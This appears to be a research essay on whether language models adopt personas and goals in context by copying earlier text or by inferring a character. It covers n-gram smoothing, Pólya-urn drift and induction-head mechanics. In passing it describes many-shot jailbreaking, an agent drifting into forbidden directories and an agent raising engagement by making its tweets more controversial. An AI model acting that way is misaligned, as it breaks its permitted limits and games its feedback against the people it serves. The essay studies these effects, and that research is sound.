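# How far copying explains in-context persona and goal adoption in language models

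## What would it mean for persona and goal adoption to be copying?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation. Its context is all the text it has to work from: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and everything the model has written so far. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. But a change of context can make a polite assistant insult its users, or make an agent that was told to cut carbon emissions pursue profit instead. Researchers call any such change in behavior in-context learning, and they disagree about how it works. The context may simply contain a pattern that the model continues. Or the model may use the context as evidence about who is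 speaking, or what that speaker wants, and base its predictions on that.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next across a huge collection of documents. Novels, speeches and forum threads are full of people, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, write that the model learns to play different characters by predicting what each might say. Post-training then teaches the model one character in particular, a helpful and honest Assistant that refuses some requests. A persona is a stable pattern of traits and manner in a model's output, and the Assistant is the default persona. The default persona can also come from context, without post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, recall an early recipe that got a rudimentary assistant out of a purely pretrained model by placing fourteen helpful conversations before the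 user's question.

Each of those fourteen conversations is a shot, or one worked example in the context. Zero-shot means no examples. A behaviour can become a hundred times more likely as shots are added and still never turn up in a sample, so many studies record the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a chosen response instead of counting how often the model misbehaves. The NLL is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that response. If examples raise the probability of a rude reply from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, its NLL falls from 9.2 to 4.6 (own illustration), but someone reading twenty sampled replies would probably not notice the change.

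### Four effects

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the context with a long fictitious dialogue in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse, then adds one more request. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used up to hundreds of such exchanges. One of its milder versions pairs harmless questions with insulting answers.

Persona drift is slower and usually unintended. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines it roughly as a model gradually moving away, over a long interaction, from the personality its provider specified. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, gives an everyday example. When a question invites the model to state a preference, it says it has none if the context holds only filler, but says it prefers Python if the context holds a long coding session.

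Goal drift concerns agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. It gives the example of a coding agent that is allowed to change only certain files but gradually strays into forbidden directories. The earlier actions in the context can also come from another agent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studies agents that take over from the record of a weaker one.

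In-context reward hacking needs a feedback loop. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) imagine an agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter. It retrieves its earlier tweets into the context and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. Reward hacking mostly happens in training, where rewards for bad behaviour alter the weights. *COBALT* (2026) studies the in-context kind, in which only the output can change. In its test case, a model has written a correct program, which it should leave unchanged, and then receives feedback from faulty tests.

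### One rude assistant, four explanations

Suppose a context contains three exchanges. A user asks for the capital of Peru, and the assistant answers "Lima, genius." The user asks how many days are in a leap year, and the assistant answers "366, genius." Then the user asks how long to boil an egg, and the assistant answers "Eight minutes, and try not to burn the water." The next question is how to get coffee out of a white shirt. Most people would expect another rude answer. Explanations of why a model would give one differ in how much they require beyond the text itself, and it makes sense to start with those that require the least.

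The simplest form is literal copying, which repeats whatever followed the same tokens earlier in the context. At the start of the reply, the only match is the start of the earlier replies, so a literal copier answers a question about laundry with "Lima" one time in three. Nobody thinks language models do only this, so a fairer comparison is the copying baseline, which mixes counts of what followed the same tokens earlier with the model's zero-shot probabilities. It would begin a sensible answer about cold water, then give "genius" a higher probability after the first comma, because that word followed two of the three earlier commas.

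Soft copying doesn't require an exact match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small two-layer transformer (the network design behind today's language models) can combine what followed every earlier stretch of text, with weights that grow exponentially with the overlap. If the weighting is steep enough, only exact matches count, so literal copying is an extreme case of soft copying. That transformer matches text token by token, but models can also match by meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found separate parts of a model for copying tokens and for copying whole words by meaning. With the token-copying parts switched off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated word for word. In the dialogue, the coffee stain is a household matter like the egg, so a soft copier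 would favour the joke about burning the water, or something close to it.

A model that infers treats the exchanges as evidence about a hidden cause. The cause may be a task (answer correctly and add an insult) or a character (someone who despises the user). Either could produce an insult unlike any earlier line. But if the user does something new, such as mentioning that she has just lost her job, the task gives no guidance, whereas a contemptuous character would probably sneer.

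Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put this in terms of probability. For a context x, a reply y and possible hidden causes c,

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x), with p(c | x) proportional to p(x | c) · p(c).

The last factor, p(c), is how likely the cause was before any evidence. In an invented example, the odds of a rude character against the usual Assistant start at 1 to 1,000, and each rude answer is ten times more likely to come from the rude character. Three rude answers make the odds even, and a fourth makes them ten to one in the rude character's favor. In the model that Bigelow and colleagues fit to real data, evidence accumulates more slowly because each further example counts for less.

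*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a case that looks like inference of a character. Facts about a historical figure were placed in the context of Llama 3.3 70B, and the experiment measured how often the model took on that figure's identity. With 32 facts, the average rate across 15 figures was 50.4%, but it was 80 to 100% for the more famous figures and 0% for the more obscure ones. A copier would have about the same amount of text to work from for both groups, so the gap presumably comes from what the model learned about each person in pretraining.

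Optimisation against feedback goes furthest beyond copying, because the model raises some measured quantity by trying things and adjusting to the results. The dialogue offers no feedback, but suppose each answer is more insulting than the last and the user scores them 3, 5 and 8. An optimiser should then write something harsher than any answer so far, but so might a predictor that extends the rising trend. Reversing the scores while keeping the answers the same would separate the two, because the optimiser would become polite while the predictor would continue the trend towards harsher answers.

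Soft copying has to be defined narrowly enough to distinguish it from inference. If two passages can count as "similar" because the same sort of person wrote them, a soft copier can reproduce anything that inference can, and the claim that models copy becomes empty. A copying account worth testing must define similarity in advance, without reference to speakers or their aims, and build its predictions from continuations that occur in the context.

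### Three tests of reducibility

The claim that an effect is just copying can be about prediction, mechanism, or how the effect responds to change, and each version needs its own test.

To test whether copying predicts the effect, one can run the copying baseline on the same context as the model and compare the two shifts, for instance the fall in NLL between no shots and a hundred. If they agree, copying is enough to predict the effect, but this reveals little about how the model works when rival explanations predict the same thing, as they do in most contexts. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a task where the explanations predict different answers. Each prompt defines made-up word endings for pairs of attributes such as small or big and one or many, shows three of the four combinations on invented words, and asks for the fourth. Reusing the closest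 example gives "wug-or-um", while applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Of 17 models, six clearly favoured the copied form, eight favoured the correct one, and three fell in between. Model size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule.

Persona questionnaires can have the same advantage. Bigelow and colleagues asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and balanced the set so that "Yes" fitted the persona for half the statements and "No" for the rest. Counting the earlier answers therefore doesn't help predict the next one.

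The test of mechanism is ablation, which means switching off the parts of the model that copy and seeing whether the effect goes away. The usual targets are induction heads, components that find an earlier match for the present text and promote what came next. The results are often inconclusive. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads in 12 models with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples, but some of those heads also scored high as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared these, removing induction heads hurt models above a billion parameters about as much as removing random heads. But they also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure induction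 heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. The conclusion about copying therefore depends on which heads an experimenter removes and which behaviour she measures. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had also pointed out that the effects of removing single heads can't simply be added up.

An effect that survives ablation may still be copying. When Yang and colleagues disabled the heads that favoured the copied answer, the preference for that answer weakened in several models but persisted. Feucht and colleagues saw something similar with ordinary English words. A model can copy these words by token or by meaning, so disabling one route does little harm to copying.

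The response-to-change test alters the context in a way that should affect either a literal copier or a predictor that infers characters, but not both. If every insult in the dialogue is given new wording, a literal copier loses the repeated phrases it relies on, while the evidence for a rude character stays as strong as before. If the user instead opens by asking for a comedy sketch, the same words still follow the same commas, so the copier's counts don't change, but the rudeness is now poor evidence about the speaker. Once the sketch ends, a predictor that infers characters should return to the Assistant's manner. Marks and colleagues describe a parallel from training, where the weights do change. Models trained on examples of insecure code can become broadly malicious, but not if the prompts in those examples explicitly request insecure code.

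Researchers have altered labels in this way, but the results are hard to interpret. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones barely hurt performance on a range of classification tasks, though it should hurt a model that copies labels. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) responded that these averages hid settings in which labels mattered a great deal. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels, and in many model families accuracy against the original labels fell for the large models but not for the small ones. It would fall both for a model that copied labels and for one that correctly inferred the reversed rule, so flipping labels cannot distinguish the two.

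### Why the tests can disagree

In one disputed toy task, an effect does well on some tests but remains in doubt on another. In 2025 Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks over a grid of 16 words, so each word was followed only by one of its neighbours. After about a thousand tokens, the model put about 90% of its probability on valid next words, and its internal representations mirrored the grid. Park and colleagues took this to mean that the model had learned the grid's structure and was using it. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argued that remembering which word followed which is enough for the task. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to about 0.40, while removing random heads left it near 0.85. A toy calculation that started from random vectors and mixed each one with its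 neighbours also produced the grid-like geometry.

Copying could therefore produce the behaviour, and ablation did most of the damage we would expect if it did. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, then changed the context by interleaving walks on the grid with walks on a ring. At an even mixture, the model's activations represented the two shapes in separate directions, whereas they argue that a plain tally of transitions should have blended them. They also transplanted activations from a grid run into a ring run and found that this favoured grid neighbours that had never followed one another in the ring run. The transplant is weaker evidence against a copying-only explanation than the separate directions are, because the grid run had included a long grid walk, and its late activations may carry over an answer that copying had produced there. They conclude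 that copying and structure inference run in parallel, and that believing and copying may not be mutually exclusive explanations.

Other work suggests that a mixture is normal. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) isolated one circuit that extracts statistics from the context and another that recognises the task, both in the same simple experimental setting. A single context could activate both. In the rude dialogue, the model may copy the word "genius" but produce the sneer about the lost job by inferring a character.

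We should therefore expect copying to explain only part of persona and goal adoption, and even a precise-looking figure for that part needs careful reading. If a hundred shots lower the NLL of a rude reply by 6, and the copying baseline lowers it by 4 on the same context, the baseline reproduces two thirds of the shift (own illustration). This doesn't show that copying causes two thirds of the shift, because inferring a rude character would also make many of the same words more likely. Switching off the copying circuits might therefore reduce the shift by far less than 4, since the other mechanism would still produce much of it.

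## What would a model that only counts and copies do?

We need an exact formula for the copying baseline to measure how far a real model departs from it. Most of the formula's parts come from speech recognition, where researchers spent decades predicting words by counting them. An n-gram is n consecutive words or tokens, and an n-gram model assumes that the next word depends only on the n − 1 words before it.

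### From raw counts to smoothed counts

With n = 2 we have a bigram model, which estimates the probability of a word w after a word v as

p(w | v) = c(v w) / c(v),

where c(v w) is how often w followed v in some training text and c(v) is how often v occurred there. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning that no other set of bigram probabilities would make the training text more probable.

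Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, train a model that only counts word pairs on three sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". The model gives "John read a book" a probability of about 0.06. That sentence isn't in the training text, but every pair of neighbouring words in it is. So a model that only counts can still write new sentences by splicing old ones. But it gives "Cher read a book" a probability of zero, because "read" never followed "Cher" in training. A speech recogniser using this model would never transcribe that sentence, however clearly someone spoke it. The problem is just as bad for measuring personas, because one unseen pair makes the NLL of a whole reply infinite.

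Smoothing methods take some probability away from what the text contains and give it to what it doesn't. Additive smoothing, also called add-alpha, pretends that every possible pair occurred a little more often than it did:

p(w | v) = (c(v w) + α) / (c(v) + αV),

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary and α is usually at most 1. With α = 1, the sentence about Cher rises from zero to 0.00003 and the one about John falls to 0.0001. This removes the zeros, but clumsily. If a vocabulary has 50,000 words and the text contains v a hundred times, adding 1 to every count leaves the real observations with only 0.2% of the total weight (own illustration). Additive smoothing also treats all unseen words alike. Chen and Goodman point out that if neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in the text, the two come out equally likely, though "the" is a far more common word.

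Jelinek-Mercer interpolation fixes this by mixing in a simpler model that ignores the previous word:

p(w | v) = λ · c(v w)/c(v) + (1 − λ) · p(w).

Now "the" gets a higher probability than "thou" after "burnish" because p(the) is larger than p(thou). The same step repeats for longer n-grams, so a three-word model is mixed with a two-word model, which is mixed with single-word frequencies. The weight λ should be high for a history that has occurred thousands of times and low for one that has occurred once. It also has to be fitted on separate data, because on the text that supplied the counts the best λ is always 1.

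Backoff, in the version that Katz proposed in 1987, consults the shorter history only when the longer one has nothing to offer:

p(w | v) = d · c(v w)/c(v) if c(v w) > 0, and β(v) · p(w) otherwise.

The discount d frees some probability for unseen pairs, and β(v) scales their share so that the probabilities add up to 1. Interpolation pulls every count towards the word's general frequency, even when the count is large and reliable, whereas Katz suggested leaving counts above five alone. The discounts for smaller counts come from the Good-Turing estimate, in which the chance of seeing something new is about equal to the share of observations so far that were of things seen exactly once. If 30 of the first 1,000 word pairs in a text occur only once, the next pair has roughly a 3% chance of being one we haven't seen (own illustration).

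All these methods fall back on how common a word is, which can mislead. "Francisco" may be frequent in a newspaper, but it follows almost nothing except "San", so it is a poor guess after any other word. Kneser-Ney smoothing therefore replaces the word's frequency with the number of different words it has followed, N(w):

p(w | v) = max(c(v w) − D, 0)/c(v) + γ(v) · N(w)/ΣN.

Here D is a fixed discount between 0 and 1, ΣN is the sum of N over all words, and γ(v) redistributes the probability removed by the discount. A variant of this method outperformed every other method Chen and Goodman tested.

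Under Kneser-Ney smoothing, a persona's catchphrase is more likely to appear in a new position if it has already followed many different words than if it has always followed the same one. In the rude dialogue of the previous section, "genius" occurs twice, but both times after a comma, so N(genius) is only 1.

Histories longer than a few words add little when predicting news text. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) tested n-grams of up to 20 words on business news. With 100,000 words of training text, improvement stopped at n = 3, and even with about 280 million words, going beyond n = 5 helped little. Most prompts contain fewer than 100,000 words, so a copier would presumably rely mostly on short matches in ordinary prose. Long matches could matter in a prompt with hundreds of near-identical exchanges, which is much more repetitive than a newspaper.

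### Adding a memory for recent text

In all these models the counts come from a fixed training text, and nothing in a new document changes them. Kuhn (1988), in *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition*, saw this as their main limitation. Suppose "man" follows "the old" 10% of the time in the training text and "band" only 1% of the time. If the last few sentences have mentioned a band several times and a man never, a human listener would bet on "band". Kuhn's solution was a cache, a short memory of recent words, which the model combines with the fixed counts:

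p(w) = k · p_cache(w) + (1 − k) · p_fixed(w).

The full model first predicts the next part of speech. Each of 19 common parts of speech has its own 200-word cache and its own weight k. On a varied sample of British English, the cache cut perplexity from 332 to 107. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make prediction as hard as it is for the model.) This huge gain may be overstated. Kuhn and de Mori presented the model in *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition* (1990) and published *Corrections to "A Cache-Based Language Model for Speech Recognition"* two years later, so it's safer not to rely on the exact figure. Goodman later concluded that caches tend to improve perplexity a lot but reduce speech recognition errors rather little.

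An earlier experiment shows why a copying model shouldn't rely too heavily on its cache. In *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, Kuhn tried several values of k, the weight given to the cache, on singular nouns. With k = 0.2, the model gave the correct noun 2.3 times the probability it had without a cache. With k = 0.9, the correct noun became 1.5 times less likely than without one. The cache contained the current noun only 25.8% of the time, and when it didn't, the model with k = 0.9 could give the correct noun only a share of the remaining 10% of its probability.

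Kuhn switched the cache on at full weight as soon as it contained five words. It would make more sense for the weight to grow with the evidence, and MacKay and Peto (1995), in *A hierarchical Dirichlet language model*, derived a rule for that:

p(w | v) = (c(v w) + A · m(w)) / (c(v) + A).

Here m is a default distribution over words, which their method learns from the text, and A sets how many observations the default is worth. The term A · m(w) is a pseudo-count, a number of imagined past sightings of w. If we rewrite the rule as an interpolation, the weight on the real counts is c(v)/(c(v) + A), so it rises as v appears more often. MacKay and Peto derived the rule by treating smoothing as Bayesian inference, which matters for the question of whether models infer characters. After training on two million words of Canadian parliamentary debate, their rule did about as well as tuned interpolation,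 with perplexities of 79.9 and 79.6 respectively on the largest test sample.

### The copying baseline for a prompt

The copying baseline is MacKay and Peto's rule with the prompt as the text to count. Instead of a previous word there is a cue, such as the start of the assistant's turn, and instead of a next word there is a behaviour. The default is the model's own zero-shot probability of that behaviour. If the cue has occurred n times in the context and the behaviour followed it c times, the baseline predicts

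p(n) = (c + A · p0) / (n + A),

where p0 is the zero-shot probability and A is the total pseudo-count. When n equals A, the examples and the model's prior habits have equal weight. For sequences that really do come from a randomly chosen Markov chain (a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one), counts plus pseudo-counts give the best possible prediction, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, explain. D'Angelo and colleagues show that attention heads can add pseudo-counts of this kind too.

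Suppose the behaviour starts at p0 = 0.01, every example shows it, and A = 16. That value is in the range MacKay and Peto found for words in preliminary experiments, where the most probable A ran from about 1.4 to about 60. The baseline then predicts the following (own illustration):

| Shots | Probability of the behaviour | Remaining gap to 1 | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 2.68 |
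| 8 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 256 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.060 |
| 1,024 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The shape of the curve follows from a line of algebra. When every example shows the behaviour, c = n, and the gap is

1 − p(n) = A(1 − p0) / (n + A).

For large n, the gap is close to A(1 − p0)/n, so quadrupling the number of shots cuts it to about a quarter. The NLL is −ln(1 − gap), which nearly equals the gap when the gap is small. Both therefore fall as 1/n, a power law, and approach a straight line with a slope of −1 on a log-log plot. So a power law in the measured NLL, as in many-shot jailbreaking, does not by itself rule out counting.

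The slope is less informative than it looks, because it approaches −1 only slowly. In the table, the NLL falls roughly as n to the power −0.44 between 1 and 8 shots, and as n to the power −0.94 between 64 and 256 shots. A straight line fitted to the first few points would therefore have a slope far shallower than −1, even for a pure copier. Inconsistent examples also change the curve. If only three quarters of them show the behaviour, its probability levels off at 0.75 and its NLL at 0.29, and only the gap between the NLL and 0.29 shrinks as 1/n.

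A sets how quickly the baseline's prediction rises with more examples. After 8 shots the baseline predicts 0.85 if A = 1.4 and 0.13 if A = 60 (own illustration). The zero-shot probability, p0, hardly matters after the first few examples. If p0 were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the prediction at 8 shots would drop only from 0.34 to 0.33. This is strange if post-training has strongly suppressed the behaviour, and it gives us a way to tell the copier from a model that infers a character. In the previous section's invented example, three rude answers brought odds of 1 to 1,000 to even, but odds of 1 to 1,000,000 would take six. The inferring model needs more evidence for a less likely character, while the copier with a fixed A needs about the same number of examples for both.

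Someone also has to decide what counts as the behaviour. If it is a particular token, a program can count it. In the rude dialogue, "genius" followed two of three commas. With A = 16 and a negligible p0, the baseline gives it a probability of 2/19, or about 0.11, after the next comma. At the start of the reply, 16/19 of the weight stays with the model's ordinary answer about coffee stains. The three earlier answers began in three different ways, so the absurd reply "Lima" gets only about 5%, whereas a literal copier would give it one in three.

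If the behaviour is "an insulting answer", someone must first recognise that three differently worded answers are all insulting. A baseline that counts labelled behaviours starts with those judgements already made, so a real model's failure to beat it wouldn't show that the model merely repeats tokens.

### When the copier reads its own output

In a long conversation, many of the examples in the context are the model's own earlier replies. A model that only counts and copies would not, on average, drift further into a behaviour as the conversation continues, even though each rude reply, for example, makes the next one more likely.

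Write S = c + A · p0 for the weight behind the behaviour and N = n + A for the total weight, so that p = S/N. The copier shows the behaviour with probability p, which adds 1 to S, and N grows by 1 either way. The expected new share is

p · (S + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − p) · S/(N + 1) = (S + p)/(N + 1)
= (pN + p)/(N + 1) = p.

The same holds at every later step, so the expected share stays at its starting value. This process is called a Pólya urn, in which you repeatedly draw a ball and put it back with another of the same colour. If eight planted examples have raised the probability of rudeness to 0.34, the average over many conversations will still be 0.34 after a thousand replies, because polite replies reinforce politeness just as rude ones reinforce rudeness.

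Single conversations behave differently. Take a copier with A = 2 that starts out equally likely to be rude or polite. If its first reply is rude, the chance of a rude second reply rises to two thirds, and if the second is rude too, the chance of a rude third reply is three quarters. Each reply changes this chance by less than 1/(N + 1), and N grows with every reply, so early replies matter most and each conversation gradually settles at its own level. For this copier, every final level between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In general, the variance of the final levels is p(1 − p)/(N + 1), with p and N taken at the start, so a large pseudo-count or many planted examples make the final levels vary less between conversations.

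With A = 16, p0 = 0.01 and no planted examples, about 55% of conversations end up with a rudeness rate below one in a thousand, and about 6% end up above one in twenty (own illustration). A researcher who watched a few dozen conversations might well find one that had become persistently rude, which would look like drift even though the average rate across all conversations had not changed.

This all assumes that the copier samples from exactly the probabilities it computes. Developers often sharpen them by setting the sampling temperature below 1, which favours the likelier options. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options, a behaviour at 0.80 then appears 94% of the time, and one at 0.34 appears only 21% of the time. If q is the sharpened probability, the expected share after one more reply is p + (q − p)/(N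 + 1). When p is above one half, q is larger than p and the share tends to grow, while a share below one half tends to shrink, so small early leads become large ones. If the sampler always takes the likeliest option, the first behaviour to take the lead appears in every later reply.

When there are more than two options, the most likely one can have less than half the probability. Suppose a stock insult has a probability of 0.34, and the remaining 0.66 is spread evenly over 66 different polite openings. A polite opening is about twice as likely as the insult, but each one has a probability of only 0.01. Squaring the probabilities and renormalising them raises the insult to about 0.95 (own illustration). A sharpened copier should therefore drift towards fixed phrases, and a repetitive manner should displace a varied one even when the varied one starts with more total probability. So average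 drift in a real model is evidence against a copier that samples from its unsharpened probabilities, but not against one that samples at a low temperature.

How long planted examples keep their influence also depends on the kind of memory. The urn keeps every example, so those planted at the start affect the average permanently. Kuhn's cache drops old words and gives the fixed model a constant share of the prediction. With k = 0.2 and p0 = 0.01, if the cache starts filled with the planted behaviour, that behaviour's average share of the cache would fall to about 0.12 by the time the copier's own output had replaced the original contents, then continue falling towards 0.01 (own illustration). In Clarkson and Robinson's *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache*, a word's influence fades gradually instead of ending when it leaves the cache. If a model only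 copies and its memory works in either of these two ways, a persona that comes only from old examples should wear off.

### What lies beyond counting

A description of a behaviour contains no examples for a copying model to count. Suppose the context contains a biography of a professor who despised his students, but no dialogue, and the user then asks for an answer in the professor's voice. The cue has never been followed by an example of the behaviour, so the baseline stays at p0. It would also stay at p0 if the context contained the facts about historical figures described earlier, unless those facts happened to include the wording of the answers.

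New wording is a less clear-cut case, because n-gram researchers found partial fixes for it. Goodman describes skipping models, which ignore one of the earlier words, so that having seen "Show Stan a good time" helps to predict the end of "Show John a good time". He also describes clustering, which groups similar words so that a model that has seen "party on Monday" and "party on Wednesday" can expect "party on Tuesday". Clustering helped less as the amount of training text grew. Both fixes carry a pattern over to a new name or weekday, but they still need most of the old sentence around it. They wouldn't enable a model that had seen "Lima, genius" to sneer at somebody who has lost her job, and if the user switched to Portuguese, the copier would find almost no matches.

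Goodman's sentence-mixture models have a separate n-gram model for each of up to 64 types of sentence, and they predicted better than a single model for all sentences. Each component only counts, but to use them a program has to infer the type of sentence from the words so far. That is inference about a hidden cause, so these models fall outside the copying baseline.

Explanations should have almost no effect on a copier either. A note above 64 rude examples saying that they show how not to answer doesn't change the counts, just as the request for a comedy sketch didn't. The note may lower the zero-shot probability p0, if we measure it with the note in place and the examples removed, but p0 has little influence after 64 examples. Cutting it from 0.01 to zero would change the baseline's prediction from 0.802 to 0.800 (own illustration). If the same note took a real model from 80% rude answers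 to 5%, the copying account could not explain the drop with any value of p0.

It isn't clear that anyone has run this baseline on persona or jailbreak contexts. D'Angelo and colleagues compared transformers with count-based predictors, but on artificial sequences with a vocabulary of five symbols, and Edelman and colleagues worked mainly with two or three. Running it on real transcripts wouldn't be hard. It requires the model's zero-shot probabilities, a tally of cues and behaviours chosen in advance, and a value for A. An experimenter who fits A to the same jailbreaking curve she wants to explain can make a copier look better than it is, much as λ comes out at 1 when it is fitted to the text that supplied the counts. She could instead fit A on harmless habits, such as ending every answer with the same sign-off, then test whether that value predicts how quickly a model picks up a persona.

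## How do transformers copy, and how much do they rely on it?

In training, transformers learn to do something close to tallying what followed earlier matches in their context. They do this with attention heads, which move information between tokens. A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token in the context and revises these lists layer by layer. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to that token and all earlier ones, then adds a mix of their information in those proportions to the token's list. Pythia-6.9B, an open model used in several of the experiments below, has 1,024 heads spread over 32 layers.

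### Two heads in sequence

Copying takes two heads in different layers. In the rude dialogue, the context contains "Lima, genius", and the model has just written another comma. A head in an early layer has already added to each token a record of the token before it, so the record at "genius" shows that it followed a comma. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, compares the current token with these records, puts most of its weight on "genius", and makes that word more likely to come next. A single layer can't do this, because nothing stored at "genius" indicates that it followed a comma until the early head has acted.

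The same rule works for any pair of tokens, so it differs from a stored table of common word pairs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines induction heads by a test in which the model receives a run of random tokens twice. Because the tokens are random, word pairs learned in pretraining don't help to predict the second run. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second run, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first run and raises that token's probability.

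That paper, which Anthropic published in March 2022, made the first broad case that these heads matter, drawing on 34 transformers and more than 50,000 head ablations. Induction heads form during a short period early in training, which is visible as a bump in the curve of prediction error. In the same period, the models acquire most of their ability to predict late tokens better than early ones. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. Some of the same heads also completed patterns much more abstract than literal repetition. The researchers hypothesized that a fuzzy version of this matching produces most in-context learning in models of every size. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but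 as medium and correlational for large models.

Edelman and colleagues studied how the circuit forms in a simpler setting, training two-layer transformers on sequences built from two or three distinct symbols. Each sequence came from a new random Markov chain, so a model could estimate the transition probabilities only from the sequence itself. At first the model gave every symbol the same probability. Then it predicted symbols according to how often they had occurred in the sequence so far, and it improved little for a long time. Rather suddenly, it then began to use which symbols had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, and its predictions came close to the optimal ones, which are computed from counts plus pseudo-counts. One-layer models never reached this stage. When each symbol depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through one more stage, from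 using pair statistics to using triple statistics, while models with one head per layer did no better than pair statistics allow.

A model stuck at the frequency stage would learn from the rude dialogue that "genius" is a common word, and might put it anywhere in a reply. That stage also seems to slow learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains whose symbol frequencies carried no information, the long plateau disappeared, and those models learned the original task faster than models trained on it directly.

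### Partial matches as smoothing

An induction head that accepts only exact matches has the same problem with zeros as raw counts. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the circuit can avoid this. In their construction for two-token histories, two first-layer heads record the last two tokens at every position, and one second-layer head compares the present history with each earlier one. Every earlier position gets the weight

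exp(β₁ · [latest token matches] + β₂ · [older token matches]),

where a bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The probability of a token m is then

p(m) = (e^κ/V + total weight of positions where m came next) / (e^κ + total weight of all positions),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The e^κ terms come from a special start token that many models receive at the beginning of every text. If there is no start token, they drop out.

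Suppose β₁ = 2, β₂ = 1, there is no start token, and the text so far contains fifteen earlier histories (own illustration):

| Match with the present history | Number | Weight of each | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens | 1 | e³ ≈ 20.1 | A |
| Latest token only | 4 | e² ≈ 7.4 | A once, B three times |
| Neither token | 10 | 1 | C |

The weights add up to 59.6. A receives 27.5 of this, B 22.2 and C 10, so their probabilities are about 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. Exact counts would give A a probability of 1 from a single observation. Doubling both match weights changes the probabilities to 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02, which is closer to exact counting.

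This resembles Jelinek-Mercer interpolation, because it mixes evidence from long and short matches. But the mixing proportions in Jelinek-Mercer are fixed in advance, whereas here they depend on which matches the text contains. If the full history has never occurred, its term is zero and the prediction depends only on the shorter matches, much as in Katz's backoff but without a separate rule. Unlike a standard n-gram model, the circuit also uses matches on the older token alone, as Goodman's skipping models do.

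The start token smooths differently. Its weight doesn't depend on the text, so it acts like a fixed number of imaginary observations, or pseudo-counts. If it weighs as much as one full match and the vocabulary has five tokens, the probability of A falls to 0.39 and that of B to 0.33, and the two tokens that have never occurred get 0.05 each (own illustration). With very steep match weights and a suitable κ, the formula becomes exactly additive smoothing. These pseudo-counts are spread evenly over the vocabulary, but those in the copying baseline follow the model's zero-shot probabilities. To reproduce the baseline, a language model would have to combine this circuit with its ordinary predictions.

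With a thousand non-matches instead of ten, A would fall from 0.46 to 0.03, so a good soft copier should match more steeply, and therefore copy more literally, as the text grows. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the best steepness. For five symbols and two-token histories with α = 1, it gives a match weight of about 1.6 at 32 tokens, which means each matching token multiplies a position's weight by about 5. At 1,024 tokens, the match weight is about 4.4 and the multiplier is about 85 (own calculation).

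To see whether training finds such a circuit, they trained two-layer transformers on sequences of five symbols in which each symbol depended on the previous two. In one version of the task, each two-symbol history had independent random continuation probabilities, which makes additive smoothing optimal. A circuit that accepted only exact matches and had no start token did as badly as raw counts on short sequences. Trained transformers came close to the optimum. Those without a start token spread their attention over partial matches, while those with one attended to exact matches and the start token. Partial matches carry no information about the next symbol in this version, so they can only have served as a substitute for pseudo-counts.

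In the other version, histories with the same latest symbol tended to have similar continuations, so partial matches were informative. The trained transformers beat additive smoothing at every fixed α tested. A hand-built circuit with only β₁ and β₂ trainable also did so, and it performed about as well as the transformers with every weight trained. The latest symbol ended up with a larger match weight than the older one, as in the illustration above.

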